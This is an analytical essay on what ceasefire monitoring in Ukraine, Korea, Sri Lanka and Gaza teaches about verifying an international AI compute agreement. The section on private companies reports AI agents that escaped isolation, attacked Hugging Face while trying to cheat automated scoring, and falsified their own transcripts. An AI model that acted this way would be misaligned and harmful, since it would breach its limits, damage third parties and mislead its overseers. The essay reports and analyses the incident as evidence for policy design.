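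Catching up takes longer than the six-month lead suggests, because there is less to absorb as the gap narrows. Gan starts with a catch-up time of twelve months, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, which shortens that time. If compute doubles every six months, a country that secretly restarts one year into the pause needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that restarts after two years needs 5.7. A monitoring system that takes ten months to detect a restart would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

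Shorter catch-up times make deterrence more expensive. If monitors uncover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance of discovery within a catch-up time of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). In Gan's game, the rival resumes development if it discovers the cheating, and the cheater's payoff is 1.0 instead of 3.2. With a 32 percent chance of discovery, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying. As *w* shrinks, *m* has to grow to keep that chance at 32 percent. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, monitoring costs more than cooperation gains once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost postpones this to month 31.8, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

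The dates come from invented values, so only the direction deserves much weight. Even that depends on compute continuing to grow, which a compute cap could prevent. Gan also points out that in this example a leader that waited out a full three-year pause would be overtaken and still reach the final milestone first, so the breakout is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. More troubling, monitoring just strong enough to deter a rational cheater would still miss 68 percent of the breakouts that did occur. An AI agreement might not survive even one missed breakout, whereas a ceasefire mission can tolerate missing that share of violations.

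### Few violations or many

Frequent ceasefire violations at least show each side how the other responds, and they give the monitors practice. Harack and colleagues note that frequent dealings favour cooperation because a cheater can expect punishment in the next round. But if the first serious AI violation is decisive, there may be no next round. Rebels who disarm are in the same position, as Park argued, so on this point evidence from civil wars is closer to the AI case than evidence from trade agreements would be.

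If violations were rare, researchers would also be unable to learn from the record which provisions work. They need dozens of failures to detect even a large effect, and an AI agreement might end after its first failure. States would have to test the monitoring directly, for instance by having a team try to evade it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends such tests along with pilot programmes.

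AI violations might not be rare, however. Late declarations, unreported chips and broken sensors could easily be common. The more such minor breaches there were, the more useful ceasefire experience would be.

### Private companies and their AI agents

Armies control their own guns, but private companies run many of the data centres that an AI agreement would cover. This helps inspectors in one way, because companies keep detailed records. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) points out that most AI companies already log their experiments and record employees' screens and keystrokes. There are no comparable records of activity on a front line. But companies also have trade secrets, and concern for those is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system. Inspectors would also be harder to recruit than ceasefire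 monitors, since ceasefire missions can borrow officers from armies. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

A company may not know what its own systems are doing. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, could exploit software flaws. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Starting on the evening of 8 July, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Three days later, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Errors had made many agents' tasks impossible, and those agents were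 looking for ways to cheat the automated scoring. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the hacking mainly to an internal research prototype that the company had never intended to release.

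The incident did not violate an international limit, because none was in force. But it resembles an attack by a unit without orders, and it shows that a developer's honest declaration about its computing can turn out to be false. Monitors who can tell whether an act was ordered would be as useful here as on a front line. They would also face the same excuse, since a government could blame its agents for something it had told them to do.

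The evidence was better and worse than on a battlefield. The agents left detailed transcripts of their actions and reasoning, but they also experimented with falsifying them. METR found successful falsification, all small in scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They published their findings more than six weeks after the attack and had access only because OpenAI had invited them.

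### Other models of verification

Proposals for AI have mostly borrowed from arms control. The best-known model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. It is particularly strong at accounting, in which operators list all the nuclear material they hold and inspectors check whether the quantities add up. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency then compares the declarations with its own findings and outside information, and reaches a conclusion about each country roughly once a year. Chips are well suited to this kind of accounting. The IAEA also gives its members help with civilian nuclear energy in return, and *Verification methods for international AI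 agreements* (2024) suggests rewarding members of an AI agreement with safe applications of AI.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors and long experience with private industry, which ceasefire missions lack. Under the chemical weapons treaty, one state can demand a "challenge inspection" of another. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, states have not used this right when a great power backed the suspect. An AI agreement may well have the same problem, since the most likely suspects are themselves great powers.

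The nuclear test ban organisation, the CTBTO, runs a network of 337 monitoring facilities all the time, whether or not anyone has made an accusation. The network can detect an undeclared test because an explosion sends waves through the ground, but a training run gives off no such distinctive signal.

All three bodies exist mainly to establish whether states comply. Ceasefire missions have more practice in dealing with a confirmed breach when both parties still want the agreement to continue.

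### Who proposes which model for AI

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose combining the designs of two of these bodies, an idea that came out of an April 2026 workshop of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. They want a new organisation built like the OPCW, with a CTBTO-style network that would continuously collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely and others when a state asked or the data looked odd. Unusual computing activity would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. That is a sensible answer to the problem of powerful patrons, but the data are only indirect evidence. False alarms are therefore likely, and somebody would have to sort them out with the state concerned, as ceasefire monitors do all the time.

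Andersson Sundén and colleagues base the design on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time and used an institution's inspectors 5 percent of the time. Treaties with more members used an institution's inspectors 47 percent of the time. The proposal treats this as strong precedent for an international inspectorate, even though it is less than half. The figures also show only what negotiators chose, not whether it worked, whereas the ceasefire studies, despite their faults, measured how long agreements lasted. And if only the United States and China signed, the same data would favour mutual inspection.

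Choussat and Khoja propose that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, with read-only access to code and internal messages, much as American and Russian inspectors once counted warheads at each other's bases. They accept that secrets would leak, because they think states can already steal them. A government that disagrees has little reason to accept the plan. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests something between mutual inspection and a neutral inspectorate, such as a technical body with staff from some of the signatory states.

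Krawec avoids the argument over institutions and looks for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools, discussing three of them in the text. A public database of open-source information on AI rates high for feasibility because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by developers rates medium, and compulsory inventories of data-centre hardware rate low because they require an authority that doesn't exist. These ratings measure only how easily someone could introduce each tool. Ranking the tools by how well they would catch cheating might well reverse the order, since a state with something to hide controls much of what it publishes and volunteers.

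Technical monitoring might eventually make some of these choices easier. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, three technical and three that rely on people such as whistleblowers. They expect that states could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. The human layers could be ready sooner, but nobody knows how effective they would be. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, likewise call for more research and testing before the two countries settle on arrangements. IFP, an American think tank, wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to start preparing verification measures.

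### Which ceasefire findings carry over

The ratings below are judgements, since there is no AI agreement to test them on.

| Ceasefire finding | Transfer to AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with compliance mechanisms outlast bare promises | Likely | Each party has the same temptation to cheat first, and a real chance of discovery reduces it |
| Such mechanisms roughly halve the risk of failure | Unlikely | The figure reflects civil wars, battle deaths and the parties who accepted monitors |
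| Monitors should be ready when the agreement begins | Likely | Chips can run from the first day, while verification equipment may take years to develop |
| Parties that accept monitors tend to want the agreement to hold | Doubtful | An honest state may refuse inspectors to protect its secrets |
| Agreements can survive small clashes | Doubtful | Minor breaches may be survivable, but nobody can reliably take back a trained model |
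| Demilitarised zones go with longer peace | Doubtful | Removing chips would also buy time, but there is no strip of ground to patrol |
| Flexible terms go with earlier violations | Unlikely | Park's score mostly measured unfinished business, and a fixed computing limit weakens as algorithms improve |

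## Rules precise enough to check

Monitors can report a violation only if the parties have agreed on what counts as one. The Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015, which aimed to end the war between Ukraine and Russian-backed separatists in the Donbas region, left much of this unsettled. Monitors watched heavy weapons there for years but could not confirm that the two sides had withdrawn them.

### What the Minsk agreements left open

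Negotiators set out general principles in a protocol of 5 September 2014 and added military details in a memorandum two weeks later. That ceasefire collapsed in January 2015. On 12 February, after negotiating overnight for 16 hours, the leaders of Ukraine, Russia, France and Germany agreed on a new "package of measures". It is only about 1,000 words long (Charap, Haberman and colleagues, 2025, *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War*). The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which already had a monitoring mission in Ukraine, was responsible for checking compliance.

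The September memorandum's list of weapons, reproduced in Kyiv Post's *OSCE releases original of Minsk ceasefire memorandum* (2014), tied each weapon's distance from the front to its maximum range: 16 kilometres for a 122 mm howitzer, 70 for a Smerch rocket launcher. But the published text defined the front only as the place where the forces stood on 19 September, without giving coordinates.

By February the separatists had advanced, most importantly around the transport junction of Debaltseve. Russia's ambassador to the United Nations circulated the text of the new package in *Letter dated 12 February 2015 from the Permanent Representative* (Churkin, 2015). Both sides were to pull back their heavy weapons "by equal distances" to create a zone at least 50 kilometres wide for artillery of 100 mm or more, and wider zones for rockets. Ukraine was to measure its distance from the actual line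 of contact, and the separatists from the September line.

Suppose the separatists had advanced 10 kilometres in between. Each side's share of the zone is 25 kilometres. A separatist howitzer 30 kilometres behind the actual front would be only 20 kilometres behind the September line, so it would be 5 kilometres inside the forbidden zone if measured from the September line but 5 kilometres outside if measured from the actual front. To settle the matter, monitors would need to know exactly where both lines ran, and the OSCE's own review of the mission reports that the signatories disagreed about that. GCSP's *Drawing a line* (2025), a ceasefire toolkit from Geneva, advises negotiators to agree on the line and write it down, because every withdrawal starts from it.

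The lack of an inventory did even more damage. In February 2015 the OSCE asked what heavy weapons each side had, where they were and where they would go. Without this information, monitors could watch ten guns leave but could not know whether an eleventh had stayed behind, or whether the ten had come back. The package didn't require anyone to supply the information. A September 2015 addendum covering tanks and lighter artillery did, but four years after the package the monitors still had no baseline figures.

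A written duty to declare was therefore not enough. The OSCE official Neukirch explains in *The Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine in Its Second Year* that the fighting had never stopped, so each side regarded a list of its weapons and storage sites as intelligence the enemy could use. The mission kept these details out of its public reports, but that didn't persuade the sides to hand them over. A list of data centres and their chips would be just as sensitive, so an AI agreement would have to settle who may see it before requiring anyone to provide it.

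The package also left responsibilities unassigned. It called for all foreign armed formations to leave Ukraine, but named no country and set no deadline. Russia denied having forces there, and the agreements neither named it as a party to the conflict nor gave it any obligations, so it could present itself as a mediator. Ukraine was to regain control of its border, but the package didn't specify who had to hand that control over. Ukraine was to reform its constitution by the end of 2015, but it was unclear whether this still applied if the ceasefire and the withdrawal never happened, so each side could describe its own inaction as a response to the other's.

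Charap and colleagues believe these flaws let both parties exploit the process, but the wording was not the only problem. The February package still sharply reduced the fighting. Some of the vagueness was probably necessary to get signatures, since Ukraine was losing ground and Russia would hardly have signed a text that called it a belligerent. The OSCE also found that violations fell for a while whenever the sides recommitted to the ceasefire, even though the definitions had not improved. Better drafting would have made non-compliance easier to demonstrate, but it would not have made the parties want to comply.

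### Sudan, Gaza and Iran

The ceasefire provisions in Sudan's 2005 peace agreement fill more than 15 pages. They list eleven functions for a political commission and sixteen for its military committee, according to Global Observatory's *Achieving a Genuine Ceasefire in Gaza*, an essay by the mediator Laurie Nathan. In the separate talks on Darfur, Nathan had to map where each side's forces were and where they would move once the ceasefire began.

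The 2025 plan for Gaza has no comparable detail. After the ceasefire began on 10 October, Israeli forces withdrew to a "yellow line" that Israel had drawn alone and whose position is uncertain in places. They have killed dozens of residents who crossed or approached it. The plan says that "all military operations, including aerial and artillery bombardment, will be suspended", but the US Secretary of State insisted that an Israeli drone strike on central Gaza at the end of October was not a violation. By 2 December the Gaza authorities had counted nearly 600 Israeli violations. Israel counted at least 18 by Hamas and its allies in the first four weeks. Nobody can reconcile these figures, because the two sides never agreed on what to count. Just Security's *Implementing the Gaza Ceasefire* (2025), also by Nathan, recommends precise rules on prohibited activities, lines of control, weapons,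 the movement of fighters and the timetable.

The truce that the United States and Iran reached on 7 April 2026 was vaguer still. Its full text had not been published by 21 May, when *From Iran to Ukraine, lasting ceasefires remain elusive* (Wise, 2026) reviewed it. President Trump announced a two-week suspension of force in return for the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz, but did not say which military actions would break the truce or who would check. The truce still outlasted the two weeks. Wise thinks this was probably because Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia refused to support an American operation to escort tankers, which Iran had threatened to answer with attacks. So a truce can survive without clear rules if something else restrains the parties, but monitors would have very little to check.

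Wise's other example concerns who is bound by an agreement. Israel maintained that its air strikes in Lebanon in May 2026 didn't violate the ceasefire between the two countries because the target, Hezbollah, was not a party to it. An AI agreement that bound governments but not companies, or companies but not their foreign subsidiaries, would invite the same argument.

These cases can't show that detail makes ceasefires last. Sudan also had peacekeepers whom the main parties had accepted, and enemies who can negotiate a 15-page agreement may already be more likely to keep the peace. Fortna found that more specific agreements between states lasted longer, even after accounting for other provisions such as demilitarised zones, but she measured specificity by an agreement's length. Charap and colleagues cite a later study of 188 ceasefires, compared with Fortna's 48, that found no effect of overall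 agreement strength on how long peace lasted. The case for precision rests more on Ukraine than on these statistics, because monitors there could not measure a distance from a line nobody had fixed.

### A margin below the limit

A demilitarised zone is a strip of land that neither side's forces may enter. A tank's presence there is a violation, so monitors don't have to work out why it entered or wait for it to fire. They can raise the alarm while the other army still has time to react.

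Fortna's cases suggest that partial separation of troops does little to keep the peace. Peace almost always lasted when at least 2 kilometres separated the troops, and it broke down in every case with only a limited or partial zone. After their 1965 war, Indian and Pakistani soldiers were less than 30 yards apart in places. But there are few such cases, and governments willing to pull back may already want peace. The width needed also depends on the weapons. Charap and colleagues think drones and long-range missiles would require far more than 2 kilometres in Ukraine. A year after the February package, OSCE monitors saw 88 battle-ready tanks parked just beyond the withdrawal lines, within easy reach of the front, according to UNIAN's *OSCE reports about 88 militant tanks along Donbas contact line*.

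The equivalent for AI would be a band below the legal limit in which developers may train models but must declare the training runs. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, the band might start at 10^23. An undeclared run at 3 × 10^23 would then be a violation, and inspectors would not need to prove that the developer meant to go past 10^24.

A tenfold margin leaves inspectors little time when a cluster is large. The ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would enter the band after seven hours and pass the limit in about three days. If inspectors need 30 days to get into a building, the run will be over long before they arrive. Any cluster of more than about 960 such chips can reach the limit from zero within those 30 days. The width of the band therefore has to be measured in time, much as the Minsk distances depended on the range of each gun. For large clusters, the duty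 to declare has to apply before a run starts.

The lesson about partial zones probably applies to AI too. An exemption for military data centres would leave a gap in the band where a government would most like to cheat. Compliance is easier to check on a battlefield, because a patrol can see a tank from the roadside, whereas only someone with access to a data centre's records can tell how far a run has got. The band also doesn't help inspectors find a data centre they don't know about.

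### One clause, drafted twice

A vague limit on training might read as follows:

> The parties shall refrain from large-scale training of advanced AI models and shall report significant training activity in a timely manner.

Two governments could sign this while disagreeing about every important word in it. A version that inspectors could use would have to be much longer:

> 1. From the moment of signature, no party shall train a model whose count exceeds 10^24 operations, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction or control to do so.
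> 2. The count includes every addition and every multiplication, at any numerical precision, that processors perform to set the model's parameters or to produce or score training data for it. Failed and repeated work counts.
> 3. A model that starts from another model's parameters starts with that model's count. If a model was already over the limit at signature, the parties may add no more than 10^22 operations to it and its descendants combined.
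> 4. Computing at different sites, at different times or by different organisations belongs to the same count if it contributes to the same model.
> 5. A party shall declare any run whose expected count exceeds 10^23 operations at least 30 days before it starts. It shall declare any cluster able to reach 10^24 operations within 30 days, whatever its use. By the fifth day of each month it shall report every declared run's count as of midnight UTC at the end of the previous month.
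> 6. If the inspectors' count is within 10 percent of the party's, the party's count stands. If theirs is higher by more than that, the party has 14 days to explain the difference. If it cannot, the inspectors' count stands.

Each paragraph closes a loophole. Without "at any numerical precision", a developer could switch to integer arithmetic and argue that it had performed no floating-point operations. The rules need to mention training data because developers increasingly have models generate and grade their own practice material, and could otherwise call that inference.

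Without the third paragraph, a developer could train a model with 9 × 10^23 operations, save it, and fine-tune it with another 9 × 10^23 as a separate run. Both runs would be legal, but the model would have received almost twice the permitted computation. A strict inheritance rule, however, would make even a small correction to an older, larger model illegal, which is why there is an allowance of 10^22 operations. The fourth paragraph prevents developers from evading the limit by splitting the work between sites or companies and then merging the results.

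The permitted error determines what access inspectors need. If they know only how many chips a site has and how long these ran, they have to guess what share of their top speed the chips reached. If they guess 40 percent when the truth could be from 30 to 50, their count of the computation is uncertain by a quarter in either direction. Inspectors can get the error down to 10 percent only if they can read the machines' logs, so a state that refuses access to them cannot credibly accept the sixth paragraph.

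A party could also understate every count by nearly 10 percent without being questioned, but it would gain little. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, the trend cited in the draft superintelligence agreement, a month of ordinary progress would give the party about the same advantage. Disputes over smaller errors would damage more trust than they protected. Gaps in the definitions are a larger danger. In Ukraine, by mid-2015, the two sides were fighting mostly with tanks and small mortars that the February package did not cover.

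### Keeping the threshold current

That same trend would undermine the clause within a few years. To hold capability steady, the limit would have to fall to a third of its level every year:

L(t) = 10^24 / 3^t,

where *t* is the number of years since signing. The table compares the two approaches. Its last column shows how long a single server with eight of the chips described above would need to reach the falling limit.

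| Years since signing | What a fixed limit allows, in signing-year FLOP | Limit under the formula | Time for one eight-chip server to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 9.9 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.1 years |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.4 months |

Reviewing the limit only occasionally would be too slow. Charap and colleagues offer the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, held every five years, as a model for ceasefires. At this rate of progress, a fixed training limit would be 243 times looser by the first conference.

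Frequent renegotiation also has problems. The flexible ceasefires Park studied failed sooner, perhaps partly because each side wanted to gain an advantage before the next talks. Charap and colleagues concede that a party might even sabotage an agreement to force new talks when the timing suits it.

A formula avoids much of this, because the parties negotiate it once and everybody already knows next year's limit. The amendment procedures and planned talks that Park scored work differently. Under Croatia's ceasefire of March 1994, for instance, the UN force could propose changes to the lines of separation, but the party concerned had to accept them before they took effect. Park's results therefore don't count directly for or against a formula.

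The formula's weak point is its assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms only double in efficiency each year, the formula is more than three times too strict after three years. If they improve fivefold each year, perhaps because AI systems are doing more of the research, it is 4.6 times too loose after the same period. An independent laboratory could correct the rate by training a reference model to a fixed score every year and counting the operations required. But companies keep their best methods secret, so the laboratory would tend to underestimate progress, and the country with the best secret methods would have a strong incentive to accept the low estimate.

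A workable compromise might let a technical body choose a divisor between 2 and 5 each year, with 3 applying automatically if the parties cannot agree. The automatic default is essential because it would tighten the limit even if the parties deadlocked over the divisor. The February package had no rule for what should follow a missed deadline. It called for local elections in the Donbas by the end of 2015. When that became impossible, the leaders extended the deadline by a year, and when the new date passed, they neither extended it again nor acknowledged that it had passed.

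Even a well-run formula stays useful for only a short time, as the last column of the table shows. At signing, a single server would need almost ten years to break the rule, so inspectors could concentrate on large sites. Three years later, it would need less than five months, and there are far too many such servers to inspect. The declaration point would also have to fall, since the limit drops below 10^23 shortly after the second year. Scheduled revision is still better than a fixed number or an open-ended promise to talk, but after two or three years the parties would need some other kind of limit.

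### Between signing and entry into force

Park's data showed that parties sometimes break a ceasefire's terms before it takes effect. The February package left time for this, because the parties signed it on 12 February and the ceasefire was to begin at 00:00 on 15 February. Fighting for Debaltseve was intense in the middle of that month, and the OSCE's monitors couldn't get into the town. Any ground that changed hands before the ceasefire moved the line from which Ukraine had to measure its withdrawal.

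The temptation would be greater for AI, because ratifying a treaty can take months or years. In 180 days, ten thousand chips could train a single model with 6.2 × 10^25 operations, 62 times the limit. If the limit stayed fixed, rivals who kept to it would need almost four years of algorithmic progress to catch up. Under the falling limit they would never catch up, because the formula is meant to hold capability where it was at signing, so a developer that rushed a model through in time would keep its lead legally.

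Stockpiling chips would be harder to notice, and a limit on training would not forbid it. A state that doubled its stock before inspectors counted it would halve the time it needed for any later breakout.

The simplest remedy is to have no gap. PILPG's *Peace Agreement Draft Language Guide* includes an option for a ceasefire to enter into force on signature, at a stated hour. Where parliaments have to ratify an agreement, governments can apply its terms provisionally in the meantime. Ukraine and the OSCE did this with their agreement on the monitoring mission's legal status. Most of it applied from signature in April 2014, but the monitors' privileges and immunities did not apply until the agreement entered into force in June.

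Tajikistan's warring parties chose the opposite order in 1994. They signed a ceasefire on 17 September that would take effect only once UN observers had deployed, which happened on 20 October. Neither side had to keep an unmonitored promise, but the ceasefire did not bind them for the first 33 days. An AI agreement should not wait for monitoring in this way, because the equipment for checking data centres might take years to develop. States would do better to halt the largest training runs when they sign, rely at first on chip sales, power use and company records, and add the exact count once inspectors can make it.

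That still doesn't cover the weeks before signature, when everyone can see an agreement coming. Negotiators could set an earlier cut-off, such as the day talks began, and treat any model trained past the limit after that date as a violation unless its owner deletes it or places it under seal. Chips bought after the cut-off would have to go to monitored sites. The parties would need reliable records of what their companies had trained since that date, so an order to preserve those records would have to be among the first things they agreed on.

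## Neutral observers and joint commissions

Even an exact limit needs someone to apply it. Under the clause drafted above, the inspectors' count can override a government's own, so governments will want to know who the inspectors are and who employs them. Ceasefire negotiators usually promise neutral observers, but a mission can be neutral in some ways and not in others.

The most visible requirement for neutral observers is that they come from countries that have not taken sides. Funding matters too, because whoever pays for a mission can also withhold the money. The chain of command matters because an officer on loan from a government may still follow its orders. Observers also need their own sources of information, or they can do little more than repeat what the parties tell them. Both sides have to accept the observers, and keep accepting them after an unwelcome report. These requirements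 can conflict, because a mission may keep a party's consent by asking it fewer awkward questions.

### Korea, where each side chose its own neutrals

The Korean armistice of 27 July 1953 stopped a war between the US-led United Nations Command (UNC) and the armies of North Korea and China. It created a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to watch for a military build-up. The text, reproduced in USC US-China Institute's *Armistice Agreement for the Restoration of the South Korean State* (1953), defines neutral nations as those "whose combatant forces have not participated in the hostilities in Korea". The UNC nominated Sweden and Switzerland. North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, both communist allies of the Soviet Union. With two members nominated by each side, the commission had nobody to break a tie. The design was otherwise careful, since the two sides shared the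 costs equally and the inspection teams took orders only from the commission.

Paragraph 13(d) of the armistice banned both sides from bringing in additional combat aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons or ammunition. They could replace what they lost or wore out, but only "piece-for-piece", with items of the same type and effectiveness. Replacements had to pass through ten named ports of entry, five on each side, and each side had to report every shipment and say what had become of the old items. The commission stationed a team at every port and kept ten mobile teams to investigate reported violations elsewhere.

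The teams saw almost nothing in the North, as Jonsson recounts in *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (2006). They had to announce inspections two hours ahead and could not examine original documents. At Manpo they checked about four trains a week, and the contents always matched the North Korean declarations exactly. Sven Grafström, the head of the Swedish delegation, found boxes of apples when he inspected a railway station at Sinuiju with a party of about 30 in November 1953.

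The split within the commission made inspections even less effective. On 12 October 1953 the UNC asked the commission to inspect the airfield at Uiju, where the UNC believed the North had smuggled in jet fighters in transport containers. The Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed the team, which eventually searched the airfield but not its surroundings and found no such containers. A Swiss member asked for the flight log to check whether the fighters at the base had arrived before or after the armistice, but the base commander refused. The Czechoslovak members wanted to report that the planes had been there during the war. The Swedish and Swiss members would not sign that, so the commission reported nothing.

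The South was more open at first, although Grafström found the UNC careless with its paperwork. From April 1954 the South imposed similar restrictions, so inspectors on both sides depended on what the authorities chose to tell them.

Time's *The End of 13D*, an American press account from 1957, reports that the North built railway lines around the inspected ports and went from no jets at the end of the war to more than 500. Time took the UNC's side, and Jonsson notes that American officials privately found the violations hard to prove. Still, few scholars doubt that inspection in the North had failed. On 31 May 1956 the UNC suspended the rules on inspection in the South. Its senior delegate complained that the North had filed 162 reports on combat material, none mentioning aircraft, while the UNC had filed 1,969. The commission withdrew all its port teams, and the last reached its headquarters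 at Panmunjom on 12 June.

The UNC kept the ban on new weapons for one more year. On 21 June 1957 it announced that it would no longer consider itself bound by paragraph 13(d) until the military balance was restored and the North showed it was willing to comply, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. Northern violations were one motive, but a secret State Department telegram to American embassies that month also lists obsolete weapons, trouble finding replacements and spare parts, and the manpower that newer weapons might save. A year earlier the department had hoped to deal with obsolete weapons without leaving the agreement. Murphy (1956), in *Letter From the Deputy Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs*, argued that a "reasonable and conscientious" reading of the armistice would allow this. The reading would have had to be generous, because the armistice required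 replacements to be of the same type and effectiveness.

### A cap on chips would have the same weak points

A cap on imports of AI chips would work much like paragraph 13(d). Each country would keep the chips it had, replace the ones that failed, and declare every shipment to inspectors. But chips are far easier to smuggle than jets. Grafström thought real control in Korea would take about a hundred inspection sites instead of five. For chips, which fit in a suitcase, no plausible number of border posts would be enough. Counting chips at the factory is more promising because TSMC makes most advanced chips, whereas North Korea's suppliers had no such bottleneck. Factory counts would still miss any chips a country made for itself.

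Chips would become obsolete faster than weapons did in Korea, because manufacturers soon stop making old models. A rule that required replacements to be the same type of chip would become impossible to follow, and one that allowed any replacement would let computing power grow without limit. The parties could avoid both problems by capping total processing capacity. If a thousand old chips each perform 4 × 10^14 operations per second and the new model performs 1.6 × 10^15, a country could replace the thousand with 250. Inspectors would also have to watch the old chips being destroyed. The armistice required only a statement of what had happened to replaced weapons, which was of little use once the parties stopped believing each other.

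### Sri Lanka, where politics elsewhere disqualified the monitors

In February 2002 the Sri Lankan government signed a ceasefire with the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, or Tamil Tigers, who were fighting for a separate state. Norway led the Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission, whose members came from five Nordic countries. According to the copy on Tamil Nation, the Tigers accepted in writing the agreement that set out the monitors' status. The mission had an average of about 45 monitors, who were unarmed and wore no uniform (Sri Lanka Brief's *How and why the Oslo sponsored Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission failed*). It inquired into complaints from the parties and the public and helped settle disputes, but Human Rights Watch pointed out that it had no power to enforce anything.

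Unlike the Korean commission, the Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission ruled on who was at fault. The table combines three of its running totals. The first comes from the mission itself. The second comes from the Sri Lanka Army's *LTTE denied SL Monitoring Mission entry fourteen times, rules SLMM* (2005). The army was a party to the conflict, but its figure is consistent with the third, which a mission spokeswoman gave to The Sunday Times (*Over three thousand Tiger CFA violations, says SLMM*).

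| Total up to | Complaints against the Tigers | Ruled violations | Complaints against the government | Ruled violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2002 | – | 502 | – | 54 |
| December 2004 | 5,459 | 2,668 | 1,012 | 115 |
| August 2005 | 5,970 | 3,006 | 1,122 | 133 |

By August 2005 the monitors had found 23 violations by the Tigers for every one by the government. They had upheld about half of the complaints against the Tigers and about one in eight of those against the government, and 815 cases were still open. In February 2006 Kamalendran reported in the same newspaper more than 2,500 violations by the Tigers and 165 by the government, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure of 3,006.

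Such a lopsided record doesn't prove bias, because neutral judges can find more fault with one side. Child recruitment alone accounted for 1,889 of the complaints against the Tigers up to the end of 2004, and the army's list of rulings against the government includes none for child recruitment. The totals could still reflect bias, since a government with police stations and clerks may document its complaints better than villagers can. The count also gives an assassination the same weight as an act of harassment, so it is a poor measure of which side did more harm.

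The Tigers put up with this record for four years. In May 2006 the European Union listed them as a terrorist organisation, and they responded by demanding that monitors from EU member states leave. The mission's Swedish head, Ulf Henricsson, replied that his staff did not represent the EU, according to The Sunday Times. The Tigers moved the deadline to 1 September but kept the demand. It covered 37 monitors from Sweden, Denmark and Finland and would leave only 20, from Norway and Iceland (The Daily Star's *Let truce monitors stay* (2006)).

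The ceasefire agreement required the mission to be Nordic and both parties to consent to any change to the agreement. Human Rights Watch (2006) reported that the three countries had apparently agreed to withdraw without the Sri Lankan government's approval. Norway and Iceland sent more people, but a spokesman told Lanka Business Online that the mission could not monitor at full strength. The mission began running its Batticaloa and Mannar offices from neighbouring districts, and moved its Trincomalee monitors out of town until the situation there improved (The Sunday Times, 2006).

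The army and the Tigers were already clashing almost daily that July, so the loss of monitors did not by itself destroy the ceasefire. In January 2008 the government ended the agreement, which also ended the mission on 16 January. *When the Going Gets Tough*, a study based on interviews and a survey of the monitors, concludes that a civilian mission can help while the parties want progress but loses most of its potential once they return to war.

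### Ukraine, where a party could veto the mission

The OSCE makes decisions by agreement among all 57 participating states, including Russia and Ukraine. In March 2014 they agreed to send a monitoring mission to Ukraine, three days after Russia formally annexed Crimea and before the war in the Donbas began. The first monitors deployed within 24 hours. According to *Presence without Power* (Friedrich and Mackiewicz, 2025), when the Minsk agreements later gave the mission a ceasefire to monitor, the states did not update its mandate, largely because they feared they could not agree on a new one.

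The mandate also had to be renewed every year, so Russia could have ended the mission at each renewal by withholding its vote. Verjee and Sticher, in *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine*, believe this is partly why the monitors avoided saying who had committed a violation.

The mission eventually had almost 700 monitors from 44 countries. Some were Russian, and colleagues suspected many or all of them of spying. Former staff told Friedrich and Mackiewicz that monitors of other nationalities also passed information to Moscow or the separatists, while Russia accused local employees of helping the Ukrainian army. Some governments also interfered with the chain of command. Governments had lent the mission most of its monitors, and some were so worried about casualties that they recalled theirs in the middle of a patrol. The separatists often blocked access to their territory, and although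 drones and cameras helped, the mission saw more of the Ukrainian side than of the separatist side.

Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 forced the mission into a chaotic evacuation. Russian shelling killed a local staff member in Kharkiv, and the occupying authorities detained several others. Soon afterwards Russia voted against extending the mandate, which closed the mission.

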